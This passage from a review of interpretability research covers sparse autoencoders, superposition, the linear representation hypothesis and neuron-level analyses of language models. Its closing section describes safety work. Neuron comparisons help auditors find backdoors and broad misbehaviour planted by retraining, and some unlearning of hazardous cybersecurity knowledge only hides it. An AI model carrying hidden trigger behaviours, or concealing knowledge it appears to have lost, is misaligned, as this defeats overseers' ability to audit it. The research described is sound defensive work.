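Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four SAE designs, each with exactly 3,200 latents, all explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The task was demanding, since k·log(n/k) is about 101 and there were only 100 dimensions, but TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while finding few of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against the method.

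### Unstable, split and missing features

If a model has one true set of features, SAEs that start from different random weights should find roughly the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that SAEs with different starting weights shared only 30% of their latents. They concluded that the set of features an SAE learns is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

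Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found less instability than Paulo and Belrose did, which may be partly because their model and dictionaries were smaller. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. On average, a latent had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Removing the latents that reappeared almost every time damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were often active on fragments of words. They changed from run to run but occupied much the same subspace, so the SAEs may have been using different axes to represent it. That subspace was large, though, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width.

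The size of the dictionary also affects what the latents represent. In a larger dictionary, a latent for cats may split into latents for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault, since both levels of description can be accurate. Absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent covers them, is harder to defend. Suppose that "starts with e" and "elephant" are features with perpendicular directions of length 1, and that both have value 1 on the word "elephant". Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ, but one latent that points halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2·λ ≈ 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to produce a "starts with e" latent that does not activate on "elephant", and anyone who monitors that latent will miss that word. Shi and colleagues report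 that Matryoshka SAEs, which also train smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by themselves, reduced a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points.

SAEs also leave part of each activation vector unexplained. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that when Gao's team replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million-latent SAE, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. A linear function of the original activation vector predicts much of the error, so the error is not simply noise. Larger dictionaries reduce it, but in the extreme case a dictionary would have one latent for every data point and explain nothing. Circuit tracing represents the error explicitly with error nodes. In an earlier study of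 circuits built from SAE latents, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that removing such nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

In 2025, a Google DeepMind team tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' messages. The team used probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples to read one property from a model's activations. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes that could use only a few SAE latents, especially on kinds of message absent from the training data. One reply is that the SAE's training data matters. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on general text usually lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on chats have one. SAEs can also find properties that nobody chose in advance, which a probe cannot do. On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent was more accurate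 than the official labels. This supports using SAEs for exploration, but it doesn't make them better than probes at detecting a known danger.

### One direction per feature

An SAE gives each latent a single direction, in line with the usual form of the linear representation hypothesis. Days of the week are a well-known difficulty for this approach. Shi and colleagues describe how Engels and colleagues found language models that represent days, months and years as points on circles, each in a two-dimensional plane. A circle suits questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, because counting forward becomes a rotation. When Engels and colleagues replaced the part of the activation vector in this plane, the model's answers changed, which is evidence that the model uses the circle.

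The circles are evidence against the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Some versions of the linear representation hypothesis now omit that claim and require only that combining features corresponds to adding vectors and that a vector's length corresponds to the feature's intensity. What the circles show is also disputed, because several correlated one-dimensional features could produce the same shape when a layer compresses them.

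*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenged even the weaker requirements. The experiments used steering, or adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt found one vector that produced four different behaviours, including replying in a negative tone, when added at four different lengths. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a longer vector should produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also found two vectors that each produced one behaviour when added alone but produced an unrelated third behaviour when added together.

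Hewitt obtained these vectors by optimising them for the result, so they may not be features that the model uses. He replied to this objection that there is no better reason to call vectors from SAEs, or from averaging activations, natural, and that optimised vectors steer models more effectively. He invited critics to define "natural" in a way that would exclude his examples. His reply weakens any argument that treats successful steering as proof that a vector is a feature. It doesn't show that a model ever produces such vectors itself, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

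Other steering results support the same conclusion. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, notes that a steering vector for a concept can work on one input and fail on another. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, took steering vectors for 950 concepts and searched the 20 most prominent SAE latents in each vector for the one matching the concept. The matching latent appeared at most 0.4% of the time. Either the steering vectors or the SAE latents are not the directions of the concepts, and the experiment can't show which.

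### What a dictionary can establish

The weekday circle also shows why an SAE can't determine how many features a layer has. An SAE could represent the circle with seven latents, one for each day, whose directions all lie in one plane. If each day is a feature, seven features share two dimensions, which is superposition. If the circle is one two-dimensional feature, it takes up both dimensions by itself, so there is no superposition. The SAE could learn the same seven latents in both cases, because SAEs are designed on the assumption that features are sparse and have one direction each.

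A large dictionary doesn't establish how many features a model has; the Gemma Scope team noted that 30 million latents would not imply 30 million features. Causal tests are better evidence than counts. If strengthening a latent changes the output as its description predicts, the latent's direction has at least that role in the model. SAE research has found many interpretable directions of this kind. But the method assumes superposition, so a dictionary alone can't confirm the hypothesis.

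## Direct studies of neurons and weights

Sparse autoencoders are worth training only if individual neurons are hard to understand, and several studies in 2023 suggested that they were. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to detect properties of a text from only a few neurons. In middle layers, they found single neurons that were enough to detect broad properties of context, such as a passage's language. In early layers, many properties required combinations of neurons, and the same neurons were part of many combinations. Shone and Dunlap list this work among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

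Other studies found neurons harder to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues had neurons in their one-layer transformer rated on a scale up to 14, the median neuron scored 0. According to Cammarata, this meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about what the neuron did. Cammarata had started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 described each neuron in GPT-2 XL and then used the descriptions to predict the neurons' activations. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

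In 2022, Anthropic researchers tried to design a network whose neurons would be easier to interpret. Their activation function, SoLU (softmax linear unit), multiplies each neuron's input by a softmax over the whole layer, so strongly driven neurons suppress the others. In a layer of two neurons, inputs of 5 and 1 would give outputs of about 4.91 and 0.02. Raters understood more of the neurons, but the model performed worse. Adding a normalisation step restored the performance, probably because it let the model rescale tiny activations and use them again. Some features seemed to have moved into these tiny activations, where a rater who looks only at a neuron's strongest responses would miss them.

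### The founding examples reconsidered

Cammarata now argues that he and his co-authors misread InceptionV1. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the neuron detects one visual feature. But his explanation would also have to account for the neuron's response to cat legs. A direct test would be to show the network V shapes without cats or cars, and cats and cars without V shapes.

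The dog circuit matters more because it was the original example of superposition. Olah and colleagues thought the network stored the car signal in dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons, and that the weights reflect ordinary generalisation. He knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

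He also retrained the network with architectural changes of the kind that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. This suggests that the old architecture was much of the reason the neurons were hard to interpret, since a shortage of neurons would have affected both versions.

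Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions represented broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds of car. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing in unrelated features, the smallest versions should instead have had the most mixed neurons. Toy networks can also respond to a shortage by dropping features, and the small image networks seem to have similarly dropped distinctions between kinds of car.

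For the mixed neurons that remain, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and adds related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together. Watching a neuron develop is better evidence of which explanation applies than finding a common theme afterwards, because people can often think of a link between two arbitrary things.

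### Circuits made of neurons

The evidence from language models had begun to change in November 2025, when a team at the research group Transluce showed that a small circuit of neurons can reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. The team's later paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". To estimate each unit's effect on this preference, they multiplied the change in its activation between singular and plural sentences by a gradient. They then kept the units with the largest effects and set all the others to their average activations. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

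F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. A circuit with F = 1 preserves the whole preference.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, so the neuron circuits were about as small as the SAE circuits. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, where the neurons' contributions have already been added together. Circuits built from those coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from neuron activations. A more accurate way of estimating each unit's effect eliminated the remaining difference between neurons and SAEs.

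In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

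These results show that a few neurons can control a behaviour, but not that those neurons affect only that behaviour. A neuron that helps with verb agreement could do something unrelated in other texts, so small circuits are compatible with superposition in the MLP. Small circuits may also still be hard to interpret. When Arora and colleagues also removed connections between neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness to stay above 80%.

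### How many neurons have one job

Most current language models use gated neurons, which can have positive or negative activations. If x is the vector a neuron reads, its activation is

a = SiLU(g·x)(u·x)

where g and u are learned directions and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The sign of a determines whether the neuron adds its output vector w to the residual stream or subtracts it. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and interprets the two poles separately, because they can respond to different things.

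In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He found similar results in much larger models. But the figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Some of its other activations seemed unrelated but turned out to predict that the next word was "boat". The auditing tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text. Cammarata accepts that such choices affect the exact percentage and warns against relying on it too heavily.

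A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on every forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2 nats per token, this increase would lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%.

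Tigges and colleagues also traced what activates each neuron and which later neurons use its output. They grouped the contexts in which the same connections mattered and called each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that had a rare mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", so the neuron could be said to have one function if shared spelling counts as a feature, or two if it doesn't.

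Tigges and colleagues then tested whether written descriptions of neurons were accurate. A model given a description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired, so the descriptions capture much of what strong activations do. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

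### What a neuron responds to and what it writes

Most earlier studies examined what makes a neuron activate, but Shone and Dunlap examined what the neuron then contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct activates on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. It could therefore seem polysemantic based on its inputs, even though its effect on the output has one clear function.

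Choi, Huang and colleagues had already published descriptions of every neuron in this model in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). Their description of this neuron covers when it activates but does not mention "John", which shows that an accurate description of a neuron's inputs can miss what those inputs have in common.

Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to interpret what neurons contribute, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is stronger evidence against superposition in the MLP than a list of inputs, because a neuron that represents two unrelated features must write the same vector for both. If it helps compute feature A, it also writes part of feature B, which other neurons must cancel. The result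 depends on the J-lens detecting such mixtures when they occur.

The finding is consistent with earlier reports of neurons that activate on unrelated inputs. A neuron can activate in almost every context and still write only one concept each time.

### Objections to the new results

Sparse activity can still involve many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The same pattern appeared in the other families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

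| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These counts are very different from the 200 neurons that control verb agreement, but the tasks also differ. Arora and colleagues measured a single choice between two words, and they held the other neurons at their average activations, which preserves whatever the test sentences have in common. The 23-model study set the other neurons to zero and measured the model's predictions as a whole. Its results are evidence that a complete explanation of a single prediction could be very long, but they do not show that any particular neuron has several functions.

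inneratom-ai also questioned how far the mixture-of-experts result generalises. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. Counting its neurons raises the share kept from about 8% to 18%, although ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective.

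The choice of text could also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argued that interpretability is most useful when a model behaves unexpectedly, and proposed testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text could fail on these inputs.

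*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet, an older image classifier, better than neurons did. This is evidence against neurons as the best units of analysis, but not for superposition, because AlexNet's features may simply be rotated away from the neuron axes.

Other researchers doubted that the October essay changed much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* relays their reactions from MIT Technology Review. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's objection would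 still apply if every neuron had one job, because researchers would still have to work out how the neurons together produce a model's behaviour.

The change since 2023 is also hard to measure because the low scores came from older models and cruder tools, and the raters used different standards. Nobody has yet applied one rubric to both generations of models. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

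### Superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that typical transformers compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity does not need to compress features.

One of Linsefors's reasons is that the residual stream has much more to hold, since the neurons of every layer write to it. Another is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Suppose a neuron reads one direction in a stream of 4,096 dimensions while 1,000 unrelated neurons each write a vector of length 1 in a random direction. Each vector overlaps the direction by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, with a random sign. Together they produce an error of about √1,000/64 ≈ 0.49, about half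 the size of a signal of length 1. If the neurons also mixed features internally, that would add further errors. A network could use some of its neurons to correct the errors, but Linsefors thinks this would probably use more neurons than it saved.

Linsefors's view is a prediction about what training produces in practice. Toy networks can learn to compute in superposition, at least under some loss functions. But the neuron studies fit her view well, because they provide evidence against MLP neurons mixing unrelated features without implying that the residual stream holds fewer features.

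Researchers disagree about whether individual neurons represent single features. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson still described neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features depending on context. They also pointed out that even a perfect set of features would leave interference weights, because features interact through the narrow residual stream. Neurons that each represented a single feature would also have interference weights, because one neuron's output vector can overlap the direction that another neuron reads even if the two are unrelated.

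A language model may store more facts than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Such combinations can represent many more facts than there are neurons, since 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs. Whether this counts as superposition depends on whether each fact is a feature or only a combination of features.

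### Splitting weights instead of activations

Whereas SAEs divide up a model's activations, parameter decomposition divides up its weights. It aims to write a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which are necessary on any given input. Each piece can be a rank-one matrix, which measures its input along one direction and produces output along another. Training searches for pieces that add up to the original matrix, while maximizing the number that can be switched off on each input without changing the model's output.

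The number of pieces can exceed the number of dimensions. In the pentagon example, the matrix that stores five features in two dimensions splits into five pieces, one for each feature. Two pieces could also make up the matrix, but most inputs would then need both, even if only one feature was active. Similarly, if 50 neurons computed 100 features in superposition, a successful decomposition would need about 100 pieces.

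This makes the number of pieces a useful check on superposition in MLP layers. Linsefors cites a decomposition of a language model, made with a method called VPD, that found fewer active MLP pieces than the model had MLP neurons. If the layers were performing many more separate computations than they have neurons, the count should have been higher. The result supports her position without relying on anyone's judgement of whether two concepts are related. But the count still depends on assumptions, because a decomposition that favours fewer pieces may merge several rare computations into one or miss some of them.

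### Neurons as tools for safety work

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons are useful for detecting and controlling what models do. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using example texts, automatic descriptions and the J-lens. Neither method required labelled examples or training a second network.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful when no labelled examples are available. The neurons' output vectors also steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

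Neurons also helped with auditing, which checks whether further training has given a model a hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the retrained model with the same neuron in the original. Their test models included some with backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger) and some in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour had caused much broader misbehaviour. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and it suggested that the retrained models reused functions their neurons already had.

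Shone and Dunlap used the same approach to examine public models that had undergone "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the unlearning that generalised best seemed to work through a mechanism similar to a backdoor.
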